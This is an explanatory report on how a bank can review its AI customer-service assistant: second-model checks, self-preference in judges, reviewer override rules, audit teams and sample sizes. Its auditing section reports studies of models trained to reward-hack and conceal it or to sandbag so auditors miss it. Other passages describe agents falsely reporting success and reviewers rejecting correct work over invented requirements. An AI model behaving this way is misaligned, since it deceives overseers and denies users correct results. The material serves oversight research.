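F1 is a single score that is high only if the reviewer finds many of the errors and raises few false alarms. Song computed it for each session and then averaged the scores. After correction for multiple comparisons, only Claude's second look in the same session differed significantly from Claude in a fresh session. GPT-5.4's lead over fresh-session Claude could therefore be due to chance. The weakest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, offered no advantage over Claude reviewing its own work. Its findings were the most likely to match a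 planted error, but it missed at least three-quarters of the planted errors.

Two reviews together found more errors when the models came from different developers. One fresh-session Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review, both given only the text, found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant (95% interval 6.7 to 22).

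But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 artifacts where both GPT-5.4 reviews succeeded, they found 76 of 145 errors, against 82 for the mixed pair, a difference that could easily be chance. The mixed pair may have beaten two Claude reviews because GPT-5.4 is different from Claude or because it is a better reviewer, and this experiment can't show which. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

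The best reviewer also varied with the material. Claude in a fresh session had the highest F1 on code, at 40.7%. On tutorials, all six conditions that used another developer's model scored higher than all four that used Claude. Song did not test these differences for significance, but they suggest that a bank should choose a reviewer by its performance on the bank's own kind of output rather than by a general ranking.

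A different model also makes its own mistakes. Song classified 187 of the other models' 1,995 false alarms (9.4%) as caused by the reviewer's own gaps or biases. In most of these, the reviewer reported that a real tool or feature didn't exist. The classification relied on keywords, and nobody validated it. Still, if a bank launches a new account after its reviewer's training data ends, the reviewer could well report that the account doesn't exist.

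These results have several limits. One model wrote all the artifacts. Nobody audited the matching program, which can credit a reviewer for pointing at the right line even if the complaint is about something else. If a reviewer finds a real error that nobody planted, the program counts it as a false alarm. In the first run, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 fresh-session reviews in English, but the program compared keywords with Korean descriptions. It may therefore have undercounted Claude's findings in the comparison that favoured the mixed pair.

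Another weakness is that the session that ran Claude's reviews transcribed the results without keeping the raw output, so Song treats even the records that remain in the analysis as unverified. The three fresh-session Claude runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the best run. In a similar comparison that Song made using another benchmark's public results, the mixed pair led by half a percentage point, indistinguishable from zero. That benchmark used older models and a different task, so it neither confirms nor refutes the main result.

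### Estimating the errors that nobody found

When two reviewers check the same material, the overlap between their findings can give an estimate of how many errors both missed. Ecologists use this method, capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark n₁ animals, release them, and later catch n₂, of which m carry a mark. If the second catch is a fair sample, its marked share, m/n₂, should be about the same as the marked share of the whole population, n₁/N. So

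N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Software engineers have borrowed the method by treating each inspector's list of defects as a catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 review sessions where nobody knew the true number of defects. Briand and colleagues later tested it on four documents after putting between 15 and 29 known defects back into each.

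Song's counts allow a similar test, although Song did not do this calculation. Fresh-session Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. The formula gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors. The two reviewers found 85 between them, so a bank that trusted this estimate would conclude that about 17 remained. There were actually 150 planted errors, so 65 remained.

The estimate is too low because the reviewers tended to find the same errors. They had 35 in common, but would have had about 24 (56 × 64 / 150) if their findings had been independent. The correlation between their misses, φ, is about 0.31. The formula gives a smaller total when the overlap is larger, so it underestimates the remaining errors when reviewers tend to miss the same ones. The Chapman estimate, a common correction for small samples, also gives 102, because the underestimate comes from correlation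 rather than sample size.

The bank can still use the method if it treats the result as a rough minimum. If two reviewers probably share blind spots and still find few of the same errors, many errors almost certainly remain. A large overlap is less informative, since it could mean either that few errors are left or that both reviewers are good at finding the same ones. The bank must also confirm each finding before counting it, because a false alarm on one list inflates the estimate.

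### A second system that answers the same question

The bank can have the second model answer the customer's question without seeing the assistant's answer, then compare the two. If they agree, the bank sends the assistant's answer; otherwise, a person or a stronger model takes over.

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested several versions of this idea with pairs of small models of at most eight billion parameters each. Disagreement between the two models' answers predicted the first model's errors with an average AUROC of 0.76 on multiple-choice questions, 0.78 to 0.79 on trivia and 0.90 on school mathematics. When the researchers showed the second model the first one's answer and asked whether it was correct, the AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.60. Larger models are probably much better at judging answers, as Khullar and colleagues' results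 suggest, but a bank with a small reviewer model may do better to have it answer the question itself.

A cheaper version saves the second model from writing anything. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a program records the probability pₜ that it assigned to each of the answer's T tokens. The program then computes the perplexity, a measure of how surprising the answer was:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pₜ)

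High perplexity under the second model flags a likely error. Perplexity is 2 if the second model gave every token a probability of 0.5, and 100 if it gave every token 0.01. This version of the check had an average AUROC between 0.62 and 0.76. It needs the second model's token probabilities, which some providers don't return.

The method fails when the two models have the same gaps in their knowledge. When one 7-billion-parameter model checked another of nearly equal accuracy on trivia, the perplexity signal had an AUROC of 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. The checked model's own uncertainty scored 0.85 on the same questions.

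*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a method for testing models on a particular application, treats disagreement between two models as strong evidence that something is worth checking, and agreement as only weak evidence that the answer is right. Its first example of a faulty translation that had passed every check was found by accident, when a second model, tried only to save money, produced a different result.

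The harder problem for the bank is deciding what counts as disagreement, since two good answers will rarely use the same words. A program would have to extract something definite from each answer, such as the fee, and compare the two. The second system should also take its fees from the current price list, not from the assistant's own documents.

### A written list of assertions

A reviewer asked only a general question such as "Is this answer acceptable?" has to decide what acceptable means. Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, proposes that people define this in advance by listing assertions that must be true of any message that complies with the law and the firm's ethical rules. A second model measures how well each sampled message agrees with each assertion. The system archives the messages that comply and sends the questionable ones to a dashboard for a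 person to review.

For factual claims, Breeden recommends asking about one item at a time and comparing the answer with the firm's own database. One of the bank's assertions might be "If the message states a fee for cash withdrawals abroad, it matches the current price list." This check would catch a fee taken from the old fee sheet, as long as the price list is up to date. It would miss an answer that omits the fee when the customer needed to know it, unless another assertion covered the omission.

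Breeden accepts that a model may share the biases of the system it checks, but he attributes the problem to vague questions and argues that checking specific assertions solves it. The white paper gives no measured detection rates to support this, and its author runs a company that offers AI monitoring to lenders. The proposal is sensible because a written list of assertions makes the review repeatable and lets other people see what it covers. But some errors of judgment remain even when the question is exact.

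If a rule is exact enough, the bank may not need a model to apply it. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) reports that a model with one general review prompt found 11 of 27 planted defects, while programs with fixed rules found all 27 and raised no false alarms on clean documents. The test favoured the programs because their rules covered the same classes of defect that the researchers planted. Some defects were also in code or bibliography files, where a reviewer of the prose could hardly see them. The model found five of the six errors in the names of reporting standards, but only one of nine breaches of style conventions.

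A sensible approach is to have the model find the fee in a free-text answer and have an ordinary program compare it with the price list. The model then doesn't have to determine what the fee should be.

### Do models favour their own outputs?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs more favourably than they deserve. A good model may give its own answers high scores because they are good, as both *Play Favorites* (2025) and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) point out, so researchers need a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings, to detect self-preference. Some judges underrate their own answers instead. *UDA* (2025) found that judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above other judges' ratings of the same answers.

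Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether exact yes-or-no criteria remove the bias. They used criteria that a program could check, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a particular test, so the right verdict was never in doubt. For each of twelve judges, they computed

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that it passed) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passed)

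A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the instruction-following criteria, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On the code tests, most judges had ratios significantly above 1. GPT-5's was about 20, although it gave the right verdict 97% of the time overall. A judge that passed 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would have that ratio.

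One possible explanation is that a strong model's few failures are subtle and hard for anyone to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only outputs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15, depending on the group, so difficulty explains only part of the preference.

Self-preference was smaller when judges assessed one output at a time than when they chose between two. A majority vote among five judges from different developers reduced it further but did not eliminate it. On medical conversations, where many criteria call for judgment, GPT-5 gave itself about four more points out of 100 than the panel did. Two judges from the Llama family showed no self-preference on these conversations.

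These judges saw each output in a new prompt that did not name its author, so a fresh session doesn't remove self-preference. A list of exact criteria doesn't remove it either, contrary to Breeden's argument. The bank can avoid the most direct form of self-preference by choosing a reviewer from another developer, but Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour models similar to themselves.

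### Errors that look like success

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied how well a language-model judge detects real errors, which, unlike planted ones, aren't limited to faults that somebody thought of. Their company runs an agent that takes food and drink orders in conversation, with a built-in judge to assess its quality. People read all the transcripts in three batches and compared their findings with the judge's. In one batch, the judge detected two of the nine recurring problems that the readers confirmed. In another, its alarm flagged none of 100 rounds, while the readers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

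These figures come from one product and one judge, so they may not apply to a better judge or a different task. But the second batch shows why a bank should not be reassured when a reviewer reports no defects. A manager who saw only the judge's report would have concluded that the system had none.

Judge models have particular trouble detecting when an agent wrongly reports success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five judges on simulated customer-service tasks, with several prompts and wordings. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at distinguishing false success from real success, even when given the full, correct task specification. On another benchmark, the judge received a checklist with the rule that an agent that had only read data could not have completed a task that required changing it. With the checklist, GPT-4o's AUROC rose from 0.39 to 0.54, which is still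 close to guessing.

Newer models may do better than these judges. The bank can also give its reviewer better evidence. If the assistant tells a customer that it has blocked a stolen card, the reviewer can confirm this in the card system's record, since the assistant's closing message isn't proof.

### When may the reviewer overrule the system?

So far, flagged answers have mostly gone to a person. A bank could save that person's time by letting the second model replace flagged answers directly, but then every false alarm could turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

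Models sometimes reject correct work or introduce errors into it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that they often reject correct code, confidently citing requirements nobody had set. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), a model that revised its answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 right ones to wrong ones. Many of its answers had reached a length limit, so the result might differ without one.

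Sending the reviewer's objection back to the assistant carries the same risk. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that when a model sees other models' answers, wrong ones mislead it more easily than right ones correct it. Labelling an answer as coming from an authority moved models towards it, whether or not it was correct. An assistant that receives a note from "the compliance reviewer" may therefore change a fee that was correct.

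*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) separates how good a reviewer is from how much power it has. In the main experiment, each task offered seven policies. Of the policies that respected one protected person's limit, the correct one came closest to what everyone wanted. The reviewer received a proposal that was correct, broke the limit, or respected the limit but was not the best choice. There were 96 tasks with all three kinds of proposal, and two models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, acted as reviewers.

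Ali then applied two rules to the same reviews. Under broad override, the reviewer's recommendation replaced the proposal whenever a program could read the recommendation. Under an evidence gate, the recommendation replaced the proposal only if the reviewer gave figures showing that the proposal broke the limit and the recommendation did not, and a program confirmed those figures against the task data.

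With broad override, each model spoiled 85 of the 96 correct proposals. The gate prevented all of this damage by design, and it repaired as many of the proposals that broke the limit as broad override did. It also blocked only two improvements for Qwen and six for Mistral to proposals that were allowed but not the best.

In a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects within a budget, the gate was more costly. It still protected many correct proposals, but broad override did much better on those that were allowed but not the best, finding the best choice more often by 51 percentage points for Qwen and 88 for Mistral. Which rule is better overall depends on how often the original system is right:

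overall effect = π_C·δ_C + π_V·δ_V + π_U·δ_U

Each π is the share of proposals that are correct (C), break the limit (V) or are allowed but not the best (U), and each δ is the gate's advantage over broad override for that kind of proposal. If no proposals break the limit, the gate does better than broad override on the project tasks when more than 46% of proposals are correct, with Qwen as reviewer, or more than 68%, with Mistral. On the policy tasks, 7% was enough with either model.

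Almost all of the bank's answers are correct, so a reviewer that can rewrite them has far more chances to spoil a correct answer than to fix a wrong one. The second model flags 239 answers a day, of which 40 are wrong and 199 are correct. Even if it fixed all 40 wrong answers, it would add more errors than it removed if it spoiled more than 40 of the 199 correct ones, or about 20%.

Ali also told the reviewers explicitly that they could retain a proposal, replace it or escalate the case. Qwen then retained all 48 correct proposals, but also left 19 of 48 violations in place. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. Neither model escalated any cases, so an instruction to ask for help when unsure is not a reliable safeguard until someone has tested that the model follows it.

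Both models are small, each task had only seven options, and a program always had the right answer, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how a current model would perform when reviewing free text. The evidence gate is still easy to adapt to the bank's fees. The second model could correct a fee only if it quoted the wrong figure from the draft and the right one from the price list, and a program confirmed both quotes. Every other objection would go to a human agent. Ali warns, though, that a gate enforces its rule even when the rule is wrong. If the bank forgets to update the price list, the second model will replace correct fees with old ones, and the program will confirm every change.

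## What does a separate review team add?

The four reviewers in the bank's risk department examine the assistant as well as its answers, so they can notice a misguided rule or an out-of-date price list that a second model would apply.

### One review from start to finish

Before they read the builders' specification, the reviewers write down what the assistant must do. They ask the complaints department, the lawyers and the branch staff what customers need. For each type of question, they define what makes an answer correct, incomplete or unsafe, and when the assistant should hand over to a person. Payzun and colleagues recommend settling such definitions before choosing any metrics. The reviewers then compare their list with the specification.

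In this invented review, the two differ on one point. Customers sometimes ask whether they can skip a few loan payments. The assistant accurately explains the terms of a payment holiday, as its specification requires. But the bank's policy is to put anyone who may be in financial difficulty through to a specialist team, which can often reduce the interest. The builders didn't know about this policy. A customer who takes the payment holiday misses help that the bank has promised, so the answer is materially wrong. The second model and the complaints readers both pass it because it matches the specification and the published terms, and they could read thousands more answers like it without finding the error.

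Next, the reviewers trace a question's path through the system: the filter on incoming messages, the search of the document store, the prompt, the supplier's model, the second model's check and the handover to an agent. They record each component's version, its owner and who can change it. They find two fee sheets in the document store, and nobody at the bank is responsible for removing old ones. This caused the wrong withdrawal fees, and the reviewers discover it before they see any wrong answers.

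They then write 25 test questions for each of 12 types, such as lost cards, overdrafts and cash withdrawals abroad. They get the expected answers from the departments that set the terms, not from the assistant's own documents. Testing by type is a good way to find faults in answers to rare questions. A random sample of 300 of the day's answers would have only a 26% chance of including any of the ten wrong withdrawal fees. But if the assistant uses the old sheet for one in five questions about withdrawals abroad, 25 such questions have a 99.6% chance of exposing the fault. The reviewers can't estimate the overall error rate from these results, because they ask rare questions far more often than customers do.

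A fixed list of questions covers only the failures that somebody expected, so the reviewers spend several days probing the assistant. They misspell questions, combine two in one message, write in other languages and put contradictory documents in a test copy of the store. They also try to get the assistant to ignore its instructions. They follow up odd answers. One reviewer notices that the assistant leaves out important conditions when it answers in Polish.

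The reviewers also read logs of real conversations, including the documents the assistant retrieved and the actions it took in other systems. An answer can look correct even when the assistant made a mistake in producing it. For example, the assistant may have quoted the right overdraft limit but taken it from another customer's file.

The review team's report lists each finding separately, with the evidence, the customers affected, the likely cause and the severity. Payzun and colleagues advise reporting results by category and including the worst cases, since averages can hide rare but severe failures. For example, a score of 290 out of 300 test questions looks good, but it doesn't show that all ten failures concern the same fee.

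Each entry stays open until the builders fix the problem or a named manager refuses in writing. The builders delete the old fee sheet the same day, and the reviewers rerun the 25 withdrawal questions to confirm that the fee is right. The new handling of payment holidays takes six weeks to build, so in the meantime the assistant passes those questions to human agents. The head of digital products refuses to pay for better Polish answers, because only a handful of customers a day write in Polish, and signs a note giving that reason and a date to reconsider the decision. The refusal may be a mistake, but if one of those customers loses money, the bank will know who accepted the risk and why.

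### How access limits the findings

The reviewers could do all this only because the builders let them see the documents and logs. Payzun and colleagues distinguish several levels of evidence, and the table shows how these levels apply to the withdrawal fee.

| Level | What the reviewers can examine | What they could learn about the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Questions and final answers | The assistant sometimes quotes 1% when the fee is 2% |
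| Grey-box | Also some internal information, such as the retrieved documents | The wrong answers come from the old fee sheet |
| White-box | Every step the system took | The search ranks the old sheet first when customers write "cash machine" |
| Replay | The same questions with one component changed | Without the old sheet, the assistant quotes 2% |

A team with only black-box access could report the wrong fee but would have to guess at its cause, and the builders might correct one answer and leave the sheet in place. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* similarly found that testing outputs alone may not be enough, and that checks at intermediate steps help with debugging. It draws on a 2025 pilot in Singapore that paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations using language models.

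*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what outside auditors of AI developers should be able to find at different levels of access. In a review of a few weeks that relies heavily on the company's own statements, auditors can find glaring gaps between its policies and its documents, but they can't tell whether staff do what the documents describe. With months of direct evidence, they can also detect careless practice and selective reporting of test results, and confirm that the system they examined is the one in use. They would still miss problems in any part they didn't sample. These are expert judgments, and nobody has measured how much more auditors find at each level.

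Even with full cooperation from the builders, the bank's reviewers can't see inside the supplier's model.

### What teams have found in trials

Researchers can test a review team by hiding something in a model and asking the team to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its trainers did not intend, and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result shows that outsiders can find a deliberately hidden fault, but four teams are too few to estimate how often they will, since the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

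A later team did much worse in an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Three or four people had to say which of five models were sandbagging, or hiding their true abilities during tests. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models helped the team identify the model it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five correctly, below the average of two and a half expected from coin tosses.

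The bank's reviewers have an easier task in one respect, because nobody designed the assistant to fool them. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, an opposing team built the models to fool the participants and gave the harmless ones odd habits to attract suspicion. But the participants knew they were looking for something specific. A bank reviewer who has found nothing by the eighth day can't tell whether the assistant is sound or the search has been poor. Neither exercise measured what share of the ordinary faults in a working product a team would find, which is what the bank would most like to know.

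People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with a language-model agent, which investigated 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The agent had ten guesses per investigation and was counted as successful if any was right. With an ordinary chat interface, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, which generated many varied prompts automatically, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that exposed a model's internal workings helped the agent with some models but made it less successful with others.

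More access doesn't guarantee more findings. The agent never used one useful tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When given summaries of earlier test conversations, it asked roughly a third as many questions of its own. It pursued the suspicions in the summaries and missed behaviours it would normally have found. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced, so a current model would probably do better. Human reviewers could easily make the same mistake if they start from the builders' list of known problems.

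### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

Even skilled reviewers with full access may have reasons not to report what they find. Some of the best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly emissions audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year randomised trial of a different system, which they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

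The trial covered 473 plants, of which 240 kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees, which for most of them was less than an honest audit would have cost. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random fifth of the new system's readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

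Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. For particulate matter, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the limit when 59% were. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from selecting more honest firms. The plants responded by polluting less, and those with the highest emissions made the largest cuts.

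The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus itself helped. They also caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

The closest parallel at a bank would be a product team that hires an outside testing firm and decides whether to hire it again. Brundage and colleagues describe similar pressure on organisations that assess AI developers, because they need the developers' goodwill to get access to future models. The bank's own reviewers report to the chief risk officer, so they face less of this pressure, though they may still want to stay on good terms with colleagues. Better incentives also don't help a reviewer who can't recognise a wrong answer, whereas Gujarat's auditors mostly needed a reason to take the reading and report it.

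Remeasurement is probably the part most worth copying. A second reviewer could re-examine a random fifth of the test answers that the first reviewer passed, without seeing the first verdict. The Gujarat bonus rewarded accuracy and paid nothing extra for finding violations. Paying the bank's reviewers per finding would produce more findings, but many would be trivial or false.

### Can anyone validate a generative model?

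Bankers disagree about whether any review of such a system can count as validation, the formal check they carry out on quantitative models before using them. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a Risk.net comment article, quotes the head of AI at a large global bank as saying, "You cannot validate a foundation model." A foundation model is a general-purpose model that can support many products, like the one beneath the bank's assistant. Validators traditionally check whether a model's design is sound and compare its predictions with real outcomes. *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance* points out that the older methods rely on a model giving a stable, repeatable output for a given input, which language models often don't do. The Risk.net article also reports that most banks skipped validation of Microsoft's Copilot assistant by classifying it as a productivity tool,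 because they were afraid of falling behind.

In the same article, Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, argues that banks should validate both the generative system and the applications built on foundation models before use. Sharma agrees that foundation models are difficult to validate in the traditional sense and that validation of the applications can't be exhaustive, but says the work exposes weaknesses, such as invented facts, that human reviewers and other controls can then address. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were already validating such tools by default before US supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance.

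Supporters of validation have also proposed ways to do it. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) keeps the two traditional parts of validation but extends the design review to cover prompts and the analysis of outcomes to cover factual errors. *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management* proposes measuring how much a model's answers change with the wording of the prompt, how stable they are and how well they agree with human judgment. It applies this approach to a model that screens alerts about possible sanctions breaches.

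The two sides disagree much less once they specify what they would validate. Nobody can test a foundation model on everything people might ask it, but the bank's reviewers can test its application, because the bank uses the model for 12 types of question and sets many of the correct answers itself. Payzun and colleagues take this position, and the AI Verify Foundation required the firms in its pilot to test the application, not just the underlying model.

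The sceptics are still right that such a validation proves less than the word suggests. It covers only the version the reviewers tested, and the supplier may change the model the following week. There is also little evidence that validated systems make fewer errors. Sharma's recommendation is based on tests whose results are confidential.

### Eleven weeks without a review

If someone uploads another outdated fee sheet the day after a review ends, and it puts the wrong fee in ten answers a day, the assistant will misinform about 770 customers before the next review begins eleven weeks later. The complaints readers, who check a sample every night, would probably notice within a week or so.

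Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend continuous automatic monitoring of the system's behaviour, extra reviews after major changes or incidents, and periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as how managers make decisions. Payzun and colleagues would also rerun selected tests whenever the bank changes a model, a prompt or a search tool. The risk team could run its 300 questions automatically between reviews. These would catch a known fault if it returned, but would probably miss a new kind of fault until someone wrote a question for it.

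More frequent reviews would need more reviewers, who are hard to find. Greg Kirczenow, who manages AI model risk at the Royal Bank of Canada, told RBC Borealis, the bank's AI research arm, that reviewers must be as expert as the developers they challenge, and that hiring them had been difficult. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety assessments of the most advanced AI. A bank's reviewers need to understand both language models and the bank's loan policies, though they don't have to come from that group.

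### Borrowed data and borrowed models

A team with too little time will be tempted to reuse the builders' test questions, which won't cover customers in financial difficulty if the builders never thought of them. Kirczenow similarly points out that the common practice of testing a model on data held back from its training shows only that the model works on similar data. The AI Verify Foundation found that no organisation in its pilot had suitable test data ready, so reviewers should expect to write much of their own. They should also select the logs themselves, because builders can leave out embarrassing conversations, even unintentionally.

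Reviewers increasingly use language models to write tests and read logs. If the risk team uses the same model as the assistant, it may reintroduce the shared faults that the bank hoped a separate team would avoid. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a project in which models from the Claude family both wrote a system's instructions and audited them. The ninth round of auditing found nothing, but the instructions could still contain inconsistencies that Claude models miss. On a public test set with seeded errors, models from OpenAI, Google and xAI each missed different errors, but together they found them all. The researchers did not repeat this multi-supplier audit on the system's real instructions.

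A model can also give the team too much to check. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra audit 32 models that predict how patients fare after a stroke. They had planted a flaw in 24 of the models. GPT-6 Astra, which could see only the models' predictions, audited each model three times, typically in about 16 minutes, and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. But of the 1,089 problems it reported that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those were real irregularities too small to meet the researchers' threshold, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. Reports about free-text answers would be harder to check by program, so the bank's reviewers would have to confirm most of them by hand before sending them to the builders.

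Liu and Yang wrote an ordinary program for the same task, and it found all 24 flaws, but they had the advantage of knowing which kinds of flaw they had planted. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) points out that when a bank compares an AI agent with manual review, it may credit the agent with discrepancies that fixed tests already report. The risk team should therefore run its 300 questions and other automatic checks first, then judge the agent by the additional confirmed faults it finds.

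## How many outputs must people read?

The bank's complaints department reads 200 randomly chosen answers a night. Whether that is enough depends on the bank's aim, which could be to find at least one error, estimate the assistant's error rate, or detect a rise in that rate. A sample large enough for one aim can be far too small for another.

The mathematics is old, but *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that no widely adopted method exists for deciding how many language-model outputs need human review. There is also little evidence from live systems. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and Barnett (2026) reviewed 94 sources, of which 78 presented an approach or a tool. Only nine of those 78 had evaluated it in live production, and 45 gave no formal evaluation.

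### Finding at least one error

If a share p of all answers is wrong, a randomly chosen answer is right with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The detection power is the probability that at least one is wrong, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − power) / ln(1 − p)

If 1% of answers are wrong, readers need 299 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, rounded up). This assumes that they recognise every wrong answer they read. If they notice only 80% of them, the rate in the formula drops from 1% to 0.8%, and they need 373 answers.

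| Share of answers that are wrong | Answers to read for 95% power | The same, if readers notice 80% of errors | Nights at 200 a night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 2 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 748 | 3 to 4 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 15 to 19 |

The old fee sheet produces ten wrong answers a day, so it belongs in the last row. The readers will probably see one of these answers within a week, but the bank has to wait two to three weeks to be 95% sure that they have.

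The same formula gives an upper bound on the error rate when readers find no errors in a sample. If they find none in n answers, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n, because an error rate that high would still produce this result 5% of the time (ln 0.05 is close to −3). Statisticians call this the rule of three. Finding no errors in 300 answers gives an upper bound of about 1%, or 1.25% if the readers notice four in five errors. Drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that nobody observed in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

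If 0.5% of the bank's answers contain errors, reviewers who read 200 a night would find no errors on 37% of nights, even if they never missed one. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in comparing two versions of a model. Two thousand runs of each version typically produced no failures. That result does not establish how often either version fails, so the researchers could not tell whether further training had made failures rarer.

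### Estimating the error rate

To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the readers need about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Measuring a rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,100 answers, or 96 nights of reading. The 6,000 answers read in a month would give a margin of about 0.18 points, so the bank could say that the rate was probably between 0.3% and 0.7%. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

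The formula doesn't include the number of answers the assistant gives in a day. A random sample of 200 answers is about as informative for a system that gives 100,000 a day as for one that gives 10,000. A team that reads a fixed percentage will therefore need more readers as volume grows, for little statistical benefit. *Mission-Critical Evals at Scale* (Lovejoy, 2025) calculates the staffing for a medical product made by Anterior. If a clinician can review 100 decisions a day, reviewing half of 1,000 decisions takes five clinicians and reviewing half of 10,000 takes 50. The percentage does matter if the purpose is to correct individual decisions, because reviewers can correct only the decisions they read.

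A larger sample won't correct the readers' own mistakes. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. They give the relation

measured rate = r·p + f·(1 − p)

where r is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. If the bank's readers notice 80% of errors and raise no false alarms, their estimate will settle at 0.4%, however many answers they read. If they also mark one correct answer in 200 as wrong, it will settle at 0.9%. When errors are rare, a small false-alarm rate distorts the estimate more than a fairly large miss rate does.

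### Noticing a change

The bank may care less about the exact error rate than about whether it has risen since last month. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a formula for detecting a rise from a known rate p₀ to a higher rate p₁:

n = [ (z₁·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

The value of z₁ sets how often the test raises an alarm when nothing has changed, and z₂ sets its power. For a one-sided test, which looks only for a rise, z₁ is 1.645 for 5% false alarms and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power.

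| Rise in the error rate | Answers to read | Nights at 200 a night |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | 240 | 2 |
| 0.5% to 1% | 1,600 | 8 |
| 0.5% to 0.75% | 5,700 | 29 |
| 0.5% to 0.6% | 32,800 | 164 |

These figures are approximate, and a correction that NIST recommends raises the 1,600 to 1,800. In 1,800 answers, the bank would expect nine wrong ones at the old rate and 18 at the doubled rate. If it raised the alarm at 15 or more, it would have a false alarm in about 4% of nine-day periods at the old rate and would catch a doubling about 79% of the time. By the end of the nine days, the assistant would have been giving 50 extra wrong answers a day throughout.

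Suppose the error rate was 0.4% until somebody changed the withdrawal fee and left the old sheet in the store, which raised the rate to 0.5%. By the formula, the readers would need about 26,600 answers, or 133 nights, to notice the rise, but they would very probably see a wrong fee within 15 nights. The bank will therefore find this fault much sooner if the readers record what is wrong with each answer and someone follows up a single unfamiliar error than if a manager only watches the monthly percentage.

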